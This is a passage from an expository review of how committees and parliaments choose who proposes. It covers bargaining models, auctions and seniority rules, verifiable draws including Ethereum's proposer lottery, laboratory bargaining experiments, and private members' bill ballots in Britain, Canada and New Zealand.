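In an auction of this kind, competition leaves at most one bidder better off than if she had lost. Suppose Ben is one of the others and expects a payoff of W before the bidding. W must then equal what he gets by losing, which is at most 0.9W, the least he would accept for his vote, so W must be zero. At least two of the three members therefore expect zero, and whoever wins the auction can find a colleague who will vote yes for nothing.

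The proposer doesn't have to give the other members anything for their votes, because they expect to bid away whatever a later turn would bring them. The predictability theorem doesn't explain this result, since nobody can rule out any member as the next proposer. If the members are equal, their bids add up to 100 units on average, so the seller collects the whole sum. If each unit Ana bids costs her only 0.8, she can outbid the others at a cost of 80 and expects to gain 20, while Ben and Clara still expect to gain nothing.

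A unanimity rule doesn't help equal members in this auction. They all expect nothing from another round, so the first proposer can win every vote without offering anything. They also lose their reason to wait for a larger sum. In the earlier example, unanimity led the committee to wait for 120 units tomorrow instead of taking 100 today. If the proposer's role were for sale, the committee would take the 100 today.

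Ali also considered a mixture, in which the highest bidder proposes with some probability and an equal lottery decides otherwise. His formulas give these results for three members under majority rule with δ at 0.9:

| Chance that the auction decides | Proposer keeps | Total bids |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 0 |
| 25% | 74.6 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 80.6 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 88.7 | 62.3 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

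A lottery still restrains the proposer somewhat when some turns to propose are for sale, and each reduction in the share for sale makes the division more equal.

*Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2024) studies a designer who values effort, such as a firm whose managers work harder to win a promotion. If she can set both the voting threshold and the terms of the contest to become proposer, she can always do best by letting the winner decide alone. The prize is then the whole sum, and she can adjust the contest to give the members whatever chances of winning she likes. The result holds even if she only wants equal chances, but her aims in the model don't include how equally the members share the money.

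Fu and colleagues also show that Yildirim's result about thresholds can fail when members differ. In their example with one impatient member and three who are more patient, total effort rises from 3.0000 to 3.0011 when the threshold goes from one vote to two, then falls to 2.51 under unanimity. The increase is tiny, and unanimity still wastes the least effort.

### A chair with known allies

Many committees let a chair choose the proposer. Ali and colleagues give an example in which a lottery with equal odds picks a new chair each round, and the chair always recognises one of her known political allies. If members learn who the next chair is only after a draft has failed, this works like a lottery over proposers, possibly with unequal odds. But a new chair rarely takes over as soon as she is named. If members know the next chair one round ahead, they can rule out everyone but her allies as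 the next proposer.

In a committee of nine that needs five votes, the current proposer takes everything if no chair has more than four allies, counting herself if she can choose herself as proposer. With larger groups of allies, the current proposer's share falls only gradually. Suppose members are very patient, the next chair is equally likely to pick any of her allies, and those allies are drawn at random each round. The current proposer then keeps an average of 85 units if the chair has five allies, 70 if she has six, and 56 if all nine members are allies.

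Drawing the chair by lot is therefore no substitute for drawing the proposer by lot. A chair could keep her intentions secret, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge the common view that opaque procedures invite corruption. If nobody can check her reasons, she could sell the proposer's role, leading to the same outcome as the auction. Naming the chair after the vote would be safer.

### Why members vote for unequal chances

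A committee that can choose its own recognition rule may not choose an equal lottery. *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage* (Eguia and Shepsle, 2012) studies a legislature in which one member proposes the recognition rule and a majority must approve it. If the rule fails to win a majority, every member has an equal chance of proposing.

Suppose Ana writes the rule for choosing who proposes first in a committee of three that is dividing 100. An equal lottery chooses any later proposer, and members lose nothing by waiting one round. Ana gives herself a two-in-three chance of proposing first, Ben one in three and Clara none. Whoever proposes keeps 66⅔ and gives 33⅓ to one colleague, chosen by coin toss. Ana's expected share is then 50, Ben's 33⅓ and Clara's 16⅔. Ben would expect the same share under the equal lottery, so he has no reason to vote against her rule.

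Ana has won a majority for her rule as she would for a division of money, but by offering Ben chances of proposing instead of money. An equal lottery can therefore lose a majority vote to an unequal one if a single member drafts the alternative. If the rule needed everyone's approval, Clara would reject any chance below one in three, and the equal lottery would stay in place.

In larger legislatures, the member who writes the rule needs more partners. Eguia and Shepsle focus on an equilibrium in which she picks her most senior colleagues as partners. The table shows their results for 15 members.

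| | Author | Seven senior colleagues, each | Seven junior members, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Expected share if the rule covers only the first draft | 30.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Expected share if the rule covers every draft | 53.3 | 6.7 | 0 |

If the rule covers every draft, the seven junior members can never propose. Their seven votes and the proposer's make a majority of eight votes, so any proposer can win their support without offering them anything and take everything.

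The legislator who writes the rule for choosing proposers could form a majority with different groups of colleagues, and Eguia and Shepsle describe several such equilibria. They argue for seniority because it helps incumbents keep their seats. If voters replace their representative, the newcomer starts at the bottom of the seniority ranking and brings less money home. McKelvey and Riezman (1992), in *Seniority in Legislatures*, had already found an equilibrium in which a legislature adopts a seniority system and voters always re-elect incumbents. According to the 1990 working paper, each session in their model begins with a majority vote on whether to have such a system.

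A seniority advantage can be harder to sustain if it lasts beyond the first proposal. In *Initial Versus Continuing Proposal Power in Legislative Seniority* (1993), McKelvey and Riezman found that members adopt seniority if it affects only the first proposal. If it also affects later proposals, senior members become less attractive as coalition partners, and no equilibrium exists in which members adopt seniority and voters re-elect them. Eguia and Shepsle find such an equilibrium with a lasting advantage, but in their model a single member designs the rule to suit a majority.

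### A draw that members can check

Even if members agree on an equal lottery, they need to know that nobody has rigged it. A public draw after each failed vote is enough for a committee that meets in one room, but members who meet online or use a computer to make the draw can't watch it. Announcing the next proposer before the vote would give them time to check the draw but would strengthen the current proposer.

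They can solve this problem by committing to the draw in advance and revealing the result only when they need it:

1. Before Ana presents her draft, each member picks a large random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. A computer can easily calculate the fingerprint from the number, but nobody can work out the number from the fingerprint or find another number that matches.
2. The committee votes on the draft. If it passes, the numbers stay secret.
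3. If it fails, all three members reveal their numbers, and everyone checks them against the fingerprints.
4. They add up the numbers and divide by three. A remainder of 0, 1 or 2 picks Ana, Ben or Clara.

One random number is enough to make the remainder random, so Clara can trust the draw if she picked her own number at random, even if she trusts neither of the others. Nobody knows the result during the vote.

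The last member to reveal a number can influence the draw. If Ben waits for the other two numbers, he can work out the result and withhold his own if he doesn't like it. If the committee then uses only the other two numbers, Ben in effect gets two draws, and his chance of proposing rises from one in three to five in nine. The committee could make anyone who withholds a number ineligible to propose next. Ben would then gain nothing for himself by withholding, but he could still do it to give an ally a second chance of being chosen.

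### Ethereum's lottery for block proposers

Ethereum, a public blockchain, continuously runs a lottery of this kind. Its participants, called validators, deposit money as a stake and take turns proposing the next block of transactions. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, put the total stake at roughly $80 billion. Proposers earn rewards from the network and can also profit from choosing which transactions to include and in what order. Other validators vote on the blocks but don't bargain over a share of these profits, so Ethereum tests the draw but provides little evidence about the bargaining models.

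Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, grouped into epochs of 32. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that the network draws a proposer for each slot independently, with odds proportional to stake. Each unit of staked money therefore carries the same odds, and one operator can hold many places in the draw, much as several seats on a committee could share one AI drafter.

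Each proposer adds a random-looking number to the draw by signing the current epoch's number with her private key. Only she can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Only one signature is valid, so she can't choose among several. She can only decide whether to publish her block or skip her turn, and skipping leaves her number out.

A validator's choice to propose a block or skip her turn matters most at the end of an epoch, when no later numbers will change the order of future proposers. With the last slot, she can choose between two possible orders, with the last two among four, and with the last three among eight. She loses the block reward for each turn she skips.

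Suppose, as a simplification, that an operator holds a tenth of the stake, every turn is worth the same, and she considers skipping only the last slot of an epoch, which she gets one time in ten. Whether she proposes or skips, the resulting order gives her an average of 3.2 turns in a later epoch. She skips if skipping would bring her at least two extra turns. In the epochs where she has this choice, she gains about half a turn on average, after subtracting any turn she gives up. This raises her share of all turns from 10 to about 10.2 per cent. Earlier research that Alpturer and colleagues cite also found the bias to be small but not negligible.

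The incentive to skip a turn grows if turns differ in value. Alpturer and colleagues found that it is stronger when the next proposer can collect part of the reward from a skipped block, or when several turns in a row are worth more than the same number of separate turns. A trader who controls consecutive blocks can wait for a larger price gap between two exchanges without a rival trading on it first. They note that skipped turns are rare on Ethereum and that there is little sign of systematic profit from consecutive blocks, so these results are mainly a warning about future changes. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) points out that validators could also auction their influence over the draw.

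Alpturer and colleagues examined two remedies. Longer epochs reduce the gains from skipping slots, and large enough fines for missing the last slots can make it close to optimal to propose every time. The fines would be higher for missing several slots in a row.

Ethereum does much less to keep the order of proposers secret. Validators can see the order for the current epoch and the next one, so they know who will propose for roughly the next 6 to 13 minutes. Until recently, changes in validators' balances could alter the next epoch's order. In *EIP-7917*, Oshitani and Drake (2025) proposed fixing the order at the start of each epoch, and Ethereum's *Fulu* specification includes the change. They wanted a reliable schedule partly for services in which upcoming proposers promise to include a transaction. The change also stops validators from adjusting their balances to influence an order they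 can partly foresee.

A committee dividing money by majority vote should not copy this schedule, since it would let the current proposer take everything. Oshitani and Drake mention a possible alternative, a secret election in which only the chosen validator knows her turn is coming. This would make it harder for attackers to target her, but it wouldn't protect the committee either. Suppose only the next proposer in the two-round game learns the result of the draw before the first vote. Ana can offer Ben and Clara 1 unit each and keep 98. At least one of them knows somebody else will propose next and take everything, so that member votes yes. To restrain Ana, the committee has to keep the result from everyone, including the winner, until the vote is over.

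## How far people use the proposer's advantage in experiments

When students play these games for money, proposers take more than anyone else but less than the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton 2021) pools the data from all majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018. Most groups agreed in the first round, and minimal winning coalitions were the most common. Students came closer to the equilibrium if they had more experience or could talk to one another.

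### The standard game

In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) had groups of three students divide $30 by majority vote under a closed rule. Every student submitted a proposal, and the computer picked one at random for a vote. If that proposal failed, everyone submitted a new one and the computer drew again, with the full $30 still available. Students played ten games with changing partners and were paid for one of the games. Some returned for a second session.

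The model predicts that the proposer keeps $20, or 67 per cent, and gives one colleague $10. In the proposals that passed, new students kept 49 per cent on average and returning students kept 55 per cent. Most proposals left one member with nothing, as predicted, but the colleague who was paid got much more than $10.

The votes explain why proposers did not keep more. Students rejected 97 per cent of offers below $10 and accepted only about half of offers of exactly $10, the predicted price of a vote. Above $10, new students accepted 78 per cent of offers and returning students 89 per cent. Frechette and colleagues estimated that a proposer who cared only about money would do best to keep 50 to 55 per cent, which is about what proposers did keep. Their estimate appears to treat a failed proposal as worth nothing. A proposer who expected $10 from the next round could ask for somewhat more,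 so the students may have offered slightly more than would maximise their earnings.

According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Fréchette and Vespa found in another experiment that about 90 per cent of votes fit the rule of accepting any share at least as large as one's continuation value. This seems to suggest that voters follow the model closely, but the rule could still be wrong about offers just above a third, which determine how much a proposer can safely keep.

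Frechette and colleagues also ran a version in which the money shrank by half after each failed vote. In theory, a vote should then cost only $5, and the proposer should keep 83 per cent. In the last three games, returning students asked for 61 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when the money did not shrink, a difference of 6 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. Voters became more willing to accept offers between a third and a half, and proposers gradually learned to ask for more. Few offers were far below a third.

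### Votes and the chance of proposing

Two other versions tested whether members with more votes get more money. Two students controlled 45 votes each and the third controlled 9. Any two had a majority, so in the model all three are equally strong. Under a rival theory, Gamson's Law, coalition partners share the money in proportion to the votes they bring. A proposer with 45 votes should then choose the member with 9 and keep 83 per cent.

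| Votes | Chance of proposing | Proposer's average share, model | Gamson's Law | Observed, new students | Observed, returning students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | Equal | 67% | 50% | 49% | 55% |
| 45, 45, 9 | Equal | 67% | 62% | 52% | 51% |
| 45, 45, 9 | In proportion to votes | 67% | 78% | 52% | 52% |

Extra votes made almost no difference to what proposers kept, but the way the computer selected proposers affected whom they paid. When the chances of proposing matched the votes, the member with 9 votes proposed only one time in 11. In the model, she makes up for this by being a partner more often, and the members with 45 votes include her in 90 per cent of their proposals. Returning students included her in 77 per cent and the other large member in 47 per cent, with some proposals paying both. With equal chances of proposing, new students included the small member only slightly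 more often than the other large member, in 64 per cent of proposals against 56 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Students in Lee and Sethi's two-round game often preferred the player more likely to propose. People may not see whose vote is easier to win unless the chances of proposing differ as obviously as 1 in 11 and 5 in 11.

### What happens when members can talk

Promises aren't binding, so talking doesn't change the equilibrium, but it does change what proposers get in experiments. In *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman (2014) had groups of five students divide 250 tokens, with a 20 per cent loss after each failed vote. The model predicts that the proposer keeps 170 and gives two other members 40 each. In some sessions, members could send each other public or private messages before the proposer made a proposal.

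In the last five games, proposers kept an average of 110 tokens without chat and 144 with it. Members mostly used the chat to say how many tokens they wanted for their vote, almost always privately. One member asked for 50 tokens and agreed to 40 when the proposer haggled. By the end, fewer than 5 per cent of members in each game appealed to fairness.

The messages helped proposers by showing them what each colleague would accept and by leading members to compete. Members voted yes 96 per cent of the time when an offer met their request. Proposers tended to give tokens to the two members who asked for the least, and members who had been left out of the previous game's coalition lowered their requests. Requests fell by about 10 tokens over the 15 games.

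Competition brought the typical price of a vote down to about 50 tokens, an equal share of the 250 among five members, but not to the predicted 40. A proposer who paid two colleagues 50 each kept 150, which was the median for proposers when members could chat.

Practice alone did not have this effect. In a 30-game session without chat, proposers kept an average of 105 tokens in the second half.

Results from later experiments differ on how much talking helps the proposer. Agranov and Tergiman report that Baranski and Kagel found a similar increase in groups of three. Baranski and Haas (2022), in *The Timing of Communication and Retaliation in Bargaining*, found a smaller increase among 186 students at New York University that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

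| Experiment | Group size | Predicted share | Without chat | With chat before the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Tergiman | 5 | 68% | 44% | 58% |
| Baranski and Kagel | 3 | 67% | 49% | 59–63% |
| Baranski and Haas | 3 | 67% | 49% | 51% |

Baranski and Haas let members keep talking during the vote, so voters could try to persuade each other to reject a proposal and share the money between themselves in the next round. Proposers kept 49 per cent, the same as without chat.

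The voting threshold matters too. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a later study by Agranov and Tergiman in which chat led to more equal divisions under unanimity. Because the proposer needed every vote, members had no reason to undercut each other and instead talked publicly about fairness.

### What happens to a failed proposer

In a stationary equilibrium, a new proposer treats the previous one like any other member. But Baranski and Morton found that groups in experiments retaliate against failed proposers and the members who supported them. Proposers who expect this have a reason to ask for less.

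Baranski and Haas measured the penalty in groups of three. The table shows what a new proposer offered the failed proposer and the remaining member, who had only voted in the previous round. The figures in brackets show how often each got anything.

| | Offer to the failed proposer | Offer to the other member |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | $5.20 (45%) | $10.33 (80%) |
| Chat before the proposal | $1.45 (14%) | $12.64 (93%) |
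| Chat before the proposal and during the vote | $1.47 (18%) | $13.14 (94%) |

A proposer who followed the model would choose one of the two colleagues at random and pay that colleague $10, so each would get $5 on average. Without chat, the member whose proposal had failed got about $5 from the next proposer, while the other member got twice as much. With chat, new proposers usually left the failed proposer out.

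Retaliation also makes votes more expensive. Suppose the next proposal passes and its author keeps the average share for her treatment. Without chat, a member who helps to defeat a draft can then expect:

- $14.60 if she proposes next
- $10.33 if the other voter proposes
- $7.70 if the failed proposer gets another turn, which is half of what that proposer leaves for the other two

After a failed vote, the other voters can expect $10.88 on average, compared with $10 in the model. With chat before the proposal, the average is $11.78. The failed proposer can expect only $8.33 without chat and $6.10 with it. Voters therefore have a selfish reason to refuse $10, and proposers have more to lose from a failed vote than in the model.

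These figures come only from groups whose first proposal failed, at most a quarter of all groups. Such groups may have had unusually greedy proposers or stubborn voters. Frechette and colleagues also looked for retaliation in their own data and found no clear sign of it.

### Why proposers hold back

Generosity is a poor explanation for how much proposers give to others. Most proposers in groups of three were willing to leave one member with nothing. Frechette and colleagues point out that people offer much less in two-person experiments where the other person can't refuse, so the risk of refusal must account for a good part of what they give when refusal is possible. Kim's results under unanimity also count against generosity.

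Voters seem to judge fairness mainly by their own share. In Frechette and colleagues' experiment, the worst-off member's share had no clear effect on how people voted. Baranski and Haas found that an extra dollar for a voter raised the chance of a yes vote by about 6 percentage points, while an extra dollar for the proposer lowered it by about 2. Many voters reject offers of less than an equal share of the total, even when delay would cost them half the money.

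The chat experiments are the best evidence that proposers hold back because they are unsure what these voters will accept. Many proposers kept more after learning that a colleague would settle for 50 tokens, which a generous proposer would have no reason to do. Chat also increased competition, so the experiments can't show how much of the increase in proposers' shares came from better information alone.

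Risk aversion can explain why proposers offer more, since they want to make sure their drafts pass. But it doesn't explain why voters usually refuse offers of less than a third, which a voter who dislikes risk should accept.

Mistakes matter in some games. In the experiments on predictability, proposers kept more when the game was short enough for students to work out who was weak. But if inexperience were the main problem, playing 30 games should have helped more. Another experiment, by Breitmoser and Tan, replaced the later rounds with a fixed payment equal to what each player could expect from them. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that behaviour changed substantially, although the two games are equivalent for people who care only about money. The best-fitting explanation was that people become more generous once their own payoff passes a reference point, so selfishness and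 uncertainty alone do not fully explain their behaviour.

Retaliation probably matters less in games with a single decision. Chat made retaliation much harsher, yet proposers who could chat kept at least as much as those who couldn't.

### When the same members meet again

Retaliation and loyalty matter more when a group has further decisions to make. In *Persistence of power*, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) had groups of three divide 200 tokens repeatedly, with a 70 per cent chance of another decision after each one. Members could chat. In one treatment, the computer drew a new proposer for every decision. In the other, members voted after each successful proposal on whether to keep the proposer for the next decision. If the proposer lost the vote, the computer drew a replacement.

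In the stationary equilibrium, which is the same in both treatments, proposers keep 147 tokens and give one colleague 53, and members always vote the proposer out because they want a chance to be proposer. The table shows what experienced groups did over the first four decisions.

| | New draw for every decision | Proposer can stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Same proposer for all four decisions | 9% | 92% |
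| Passed proposals that paid only two members | 28% | 58% |
| Passed proposals that split the money equally among all three | 60% | 27% |
| First proposer's total, out of 800 tokens | 265 | 355 |

Proposers who could stay on kept their position by paying one ally. Those who paid only one colleague chose the same person again 90 per cent of the time, usually for the same share. The ally voted to keep the proposer, and the third member could receive nothing for decision after decision.

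When the proposer was drawn again for each decision, the first proposer's total was almost exactly an equal share. That would be true on average even if every proposer were greedy, provided the draws evened out, but most individual decisions were equal too. Only 28 per cent of agreements left somebody out, compared with about 75 per cent in Baranski and Haas's groups of three, which could also chat but made only one decision together.

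Proposers had good reason to include everyone. When a member who had been left out later became the proposer and paid only one colleague, she left out the previous proposer 83 per cent of the time. Former partners who became the proposer included the previous one 82 per cent of the time. A random draw between decisions can therefore restrain a proposer within each decision, because the members she leaves out may soon become proposers. Agranov and colleagues did not test a fixed rotation, in which the proposer would know whose turn came next.

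### Stakes, experience and acting for others

All these experiments used students playing for modest sums. Frechette and colleagues note that people in two-person bargaining games still reject low offers when the stakes are much higher. That is only weak evidence about committees, since a proposer who needs only a majority can replace a stubborn member with one who will accept less.

Students who had played before asked for more in some versions of the game but not in others. In the experiment on amendments, students learned to demand more under the closed rule after playing alongside someone programmed to be greedy. Professional negotiators also talk before they vote and often know what their colleagues will accept, which suggests that in a one-off decision they would use more of the proposer's advantage than students who can't communicate. If they expect to deal with each other for years,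 the threat of being left out later could lead them to use less of it.

These games also don't show how people bargain for others. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004) compare a student who controls a block of votes to a party leader in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, but in the games described here the student kept all the money the block won. A real representative might feel obliged to get as much as possible for her voters when she proposes, and to refuse a small share when someone else proposes.

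Parties in coalition governments tend to get cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats, so the party that forms the government appears to gain little from proposing, but this pattern is not enough to show that politicians hold back as proposers. Frechette and colleagues simulated 198 elections in which every player followed the Baron–Ferejohn model exactly, then analysed the results with the kind of regression that researchers use for cabinets. Blocks with more votes still appeared to get larger shares because of their votes, when in fact they got more because they proposed more often.

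## Parliaments and councils that draw or rotate proposers

Browne and Franklin (1973) found in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies* that coalition parties share out ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, with a small bonus for small parties. The Baron–Ferejohn model instead predicts a large advantage for the formateur, the party that leads the talks, because it acts as the proposer.

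But the two predictions are often hard to tell apart. Suppose three parties have 45, 35 and 20 of 100 seats, so any two can form a majority. If the parties are patient and equally likely to be chosen as formateur, then in the model the formateur gets two thirds of the ministries, however many seats it has.

| Formateur's seats | Partner's seats | Formateur's share, model | Formateur's share, in proportion to seats |
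|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| 45 | 35 | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| 35 | 20 | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 35 | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| 20 | 45 | 66.7% | 30.8% |

Both theories predict nearly the same outcome when the largest party governs with the smallest. Their predictions differ sharply only when a small party leads the talks, which is unusual.

Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, argued that earlier researchers had missed the formateur's advantage because they measured bargaining power by counting seats. A party's bargaining power depends on how useful it is for building a majority, and in the example all three parties are equally useful. Using this measure for governments formed between 1946 and 2001, they found a substantial advantage for formateurs. Warwick and Druckman (2006), in *The Portfolio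 Allocation Paradox*, instead weighted each ministry by its importance, as rated by experts, and found that parties' shares were still roughly proportional to their seats.

Coalition parties also bargain over more than ministries. A formateur might accept a proportional share of the posts and take its advantage in policy instead, or hold back because it will need the same partners after the next election. The cabinet data are therefore evidence against the claim that a formateur takes most of the posts just because it makes the offer, but they don't show that proposing gives no advantage.

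### Road money and committee chairs in Congress

Researchers can measure proposal power more directly in the US Congress, since committees draft the bills and some of the money goes to identifiable districts. In *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power*, Knight (2005) studied transport projects that Congress approved in 1991 and 1998. Members of the committee that wrote the transport bills got more project money for their districts than other representatives did, as bargaining models predict. The evidence was mixed on whether the size of the difference matched the models' predictions.

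Committee members might have won more money for their districts even without their seats. For example, a representative whose district needs new roads has good reason to seek a seat on the transport committee, and might have brought home more road money anyway. Berry and Fowler (2016), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, addressed this by comparing the same member's district when the member held a given seat and when the member did not.

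Suppose a district gets $32 million a year when its representative sits on the committee and $30 million when she doesn't, while a district that never has a member on the committee gets $20 million. Comparing the two districts suggests that the seat is worth $12 million a year, but the first district gets only $2 million more when its representative holds the seat.

Berry and Fowler applied this method to decades of federal spending in every policy area. They found that seats on important committees brought districts little extra money. The exceptions were the "cardinals", who chair the subcommittees that write the annual spending bills. Their districts got more, but only from programmes their own subcommittees oversaw.

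Berry and Fowler (2018) used the same method in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* to study members' success in passing bills, their campaign contributions and how much lobbyists seemed to value access to them. Again, chairs gained and ordinary committee members mostly didn't.

This pattern is easier to reconcile with the bargaining models than it first appears. A congressional committee can have dozens of members, but its chair has much more control over the draft than the other members do. If the chair is the real proposer, an ordinary committee member is closer to Ben or Clara than to Ana.

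Other evidence suggests that ordinary members have some influence. The Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?* presents Leah Rosenstiel's research on how Congress distributes grants. She found that committee members still change policy to benefit their states. A broad measure of federal spending could miss such changes, because formulas allocate much of the money and one new committee member can't quickly rewrite them.

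Chairs also differ from other members in ways that a comparison over time can't fully account for. They usually get the job after many years in Congress, when they may have gained influence for other reasons. A lottery avoids this problem because its outcome doesn't depend on a member's ability, experience or district.

### How parliaments draw members' bills

In Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the government introduces most bills that become law, but parliament sets aside some time for bills from other members. All three countries use a lottery to decide who gets that time.

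The British House of Commons draws 20 names for private members' bills at the start of each session, which usually lasts about a year. MPs who are not ministers can enter without having a bill. They don't have to name a subject either, according to the Countryside Alliance's *Ballot drawn for Private Members’ Bills* (2026). A deputy speaker takes numbered balls from a bowl and reads out the winners in reverse order, according to the Hansard Society. Parliamentary staff help all 20 winners draft their bills, and the first ten can also claim up to £200 for drafting costs, a limit set in 1971.

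Winners then compete for limited time, which the Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) puts at 13 Fridays, or about 65 hours. According to the UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill ballot* (2023), 415 MPs entered in 2023, and only the first seven names were sure of a full day's debate. Each entrant had a 4.8 per cent chance of being among the 20 winners and a 1.7 per cent chance of being among the first seven.

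Since 2004, Canada's House of Commons has drawn lots at the start of each parliament to set the order in which members may each propose a bill or motion. The draw excludes ministers and their parliamentary secretaries. The parliament always ends before everyone has had a turn. Over six parliaments up to 2021, 599 of 1,266 members who later stood for re-election were drawn early enough to get a turn, and 573 of them used it.

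New Zealand's parliament has room on its agenda for eight members' bills awaiting their first debate, and it draws a new one whenever a place opens up. Morelli, Osnabrügge and Vannoni (2018), in *Legislative Activity and Private Benefits*, counted 47 draws from 2009 to 2016. Each member outside the cabinet can have one bill in the draw, and since 2011 that bill has had to be fully drafted. Bills that aren't drawn stay in for the next draw. Before the ballot was introduced, parliament took members' bills on a first-come, first-served basis (Williams and Indridason 2014, *Luck of the Draw?*).

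The table compares a member's chances. The British figure assumes five annual ballots like the one in 2023, and the New Zealand figure assumes that a member enters every draw during a three-year term.

| | Chance of at least one place during a parliament | How many proposals succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22%, or 8% for a place in the first seven | 7 of the 20 ballot bills in the 2019–21 session |
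| Canada | 47% | 63% from the governing party, 23% from the opposition, including motions |
| New Zealand | About 50% | 16 of 117 bills drawn from 2009 to 2016 |

New Zealand holds draws often, so members have many small chances to win. Canada holds a single draw that sets the order for the whole parliament. A new British MP could well serve a full five-year term without winning a draw.

The British ballot also shows that a fair draw can produce uneven results. The BBC's *Conservatives lose out in lottery to bring in new laws* reported that the 2024 ballot picked 15 Labour MPs, four Liberal Democrats and one member of a small Northern Irish party, but no Conservatives. A party that supplies a tenth of the entrants has about a 12 per cent chance of winning none of the 20 places.

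### What a winner still lacks

Winning a place in the ballot matters a great deal for a British member's bill. All seven members' bills that became law in the 2019–21 session started in the ballot, according to PoliticsHome. MPs have introduced 1,808 bills by the two main alternative routes since 1988, and only 16 of them became law.

But a place in the queue gives much less power than the proposer's role in the Baron–Ferejohn model. In the model, the committee must vote on Ana's draft, which takes effect if it passes. The winner of a British draw may never get a vote, because the government largely controls parliamentary time, as the Institute for Government notes, and a few opponents can keep talking until the time runs out.

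The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater came first in the 2024 private members' bill ballot and introduced one of the best-known recent bills, which would have allowed assisted dying for terminally ill people. The House of Commons approved it in the summer of 2025, but opponents in the House of Lords talked until it ran out of time in April 2026. The BBC's *Sir Desmond Swayne tops private members bill ballot* reported that supporters then had to hope a winner of the next ballot would take it up. The Christian Institute's *Private Members’ Bill ballot* reported that more than 400 MPs entered that ballot.

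In the model, a failed draft leads to a new draw on the same question. Here the winners of the next draw can choose any subject, so opponents of a bill gain more from delaying it. A member who votes no also has little reason to expect to write the next draft on the subject, so the proposer should be able to win her vote with a smaller concession.

A member who wins the draw usually has little money to offer either. New Zealand's government can veto members' bills that would substantially affect the budget, so a winner there can't build a majority by funding some districts and not others. Most members' bills are closer to the setter model, with existing law as the reversion point, although other members can often amend them.

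If party leaders can also tell their members how to vote, the governing party decides whether most bills pass. Canada's success rates fit this. Its lottery treats members of all parties alike, but proposals from the governing party pass almost three times as often as those from the opposition.

A government without a majority has less control. In 2006 the Canadian opposition member Pablo Rodriguez introduced a bill requiring the Conservative government to meet Canada's targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases. The bill passed in 2007 with every opposition party's support, although it contradicted the government's stated policy (Sevi and Green 2025, *Legislative reciprocity*). The lottery gave the opposition a chance to use the majority it already had. The government still controlled how the law was carried out, and in 2011 it announced that Canada would leave the treaty.

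### Natural experiments with the ballots

Because winners are chosen at random, any systematic difference between winners and losers afterwards should come from winning. Loewen, Koop and colleagues used Canada's first two lotteries to study whether winners did better at the next election (*A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success*, 2014). They found little effect overall, but members of the governing party who won the right to propose gained 2.7 percentage points of the vote. They suggested that voters reward proposals that are likely to pass.

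The pattern did not hold in any of the next four parliaments. In each, winning helped members of the governing party less than it helped the opposition, if it helped at all. Across all six parliaments, winners gained an average of 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.4 to 1.6), and the estimated gain for members of the governing party was less than 0.1 points. The earlier pattern came from looking separately at government and opposition members in only two parliaments, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

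In New Zealand, Williams and Indridason found that voters thought more highly of local MPs whose bills were drawn in the ballot. However, Morelli and colleagues report that Williams and Indridason found no effect on those MPs' vote shares. Members elected from party lists may have moved up their party's list after proposing a bill, but the evidence was weak.

Morelli and colleagues studied the gifts, such as paid trips, and payments for outside work, such as consulting fees, that New Zealand's MPs must declare. Winning the ballot raised an MP's chance of receiving gifts or payments that year by 7 per cent. The gain seems to have gone to MPs whose bills became law, since those whose bills failed did no better than MPs who had never won.

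Among the winners, passing a bill raised the chance of gifts or payments by 33 per cent. Morelli and colleagues argue that companies and associations favour MPs who look likely to have influence later. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the ballot decides whose bill parliament considers, but not whose bill passes. An MP with powerful friends may find it easier both to pass a bill and to attract gifts. The comparison also rests on only 16 successful bills.

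Morelli and colleagues cite Horiuchi and John's *Opportunities in parliament and political careers* (2016) as evidence that proposing legislation helps British MPs build a career inside parliament. MPs may therefore gain from a bill even if their voters hardly notice it, since party leaders decide on promotions.

These studies compare members who could propose with members who couldn't, and they count votes at the next election, gifts or promotions instead of what the law gave each member. They therefore don't measure proposal power as the models define it. They can also miss what a proposer most wanted, since Leadbeater presumably cared much more about changing the law on assisted dying than about an extra half a percentage point of the vote.

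Sevi and Green study the bargaining more directly. Canadian members can formally add their names in support of each other's bills, which is known as seconding, and a member with a proposal coming up has a reason to trade support. If members made such trades, those with good lottery numbers should have seconded more bills than those with bad ones, but the difference was small. Members who had been able to propose bills, and so attract seconds, in one parliament were also only slightly more likely to second others' bills in the next.

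Sevi and Green conclude that members mostly second bills from like-minded colleagues, although the estimates are still uncertain. Members give up very little by seconding a bill, so seconding may be weak evidence about deals over votes. But if winners of the draw rarely offer anything in exchange for support, the amount they would have to offer for a vote may not matter much for members' bills.

### The rotating presidency of the EU Council

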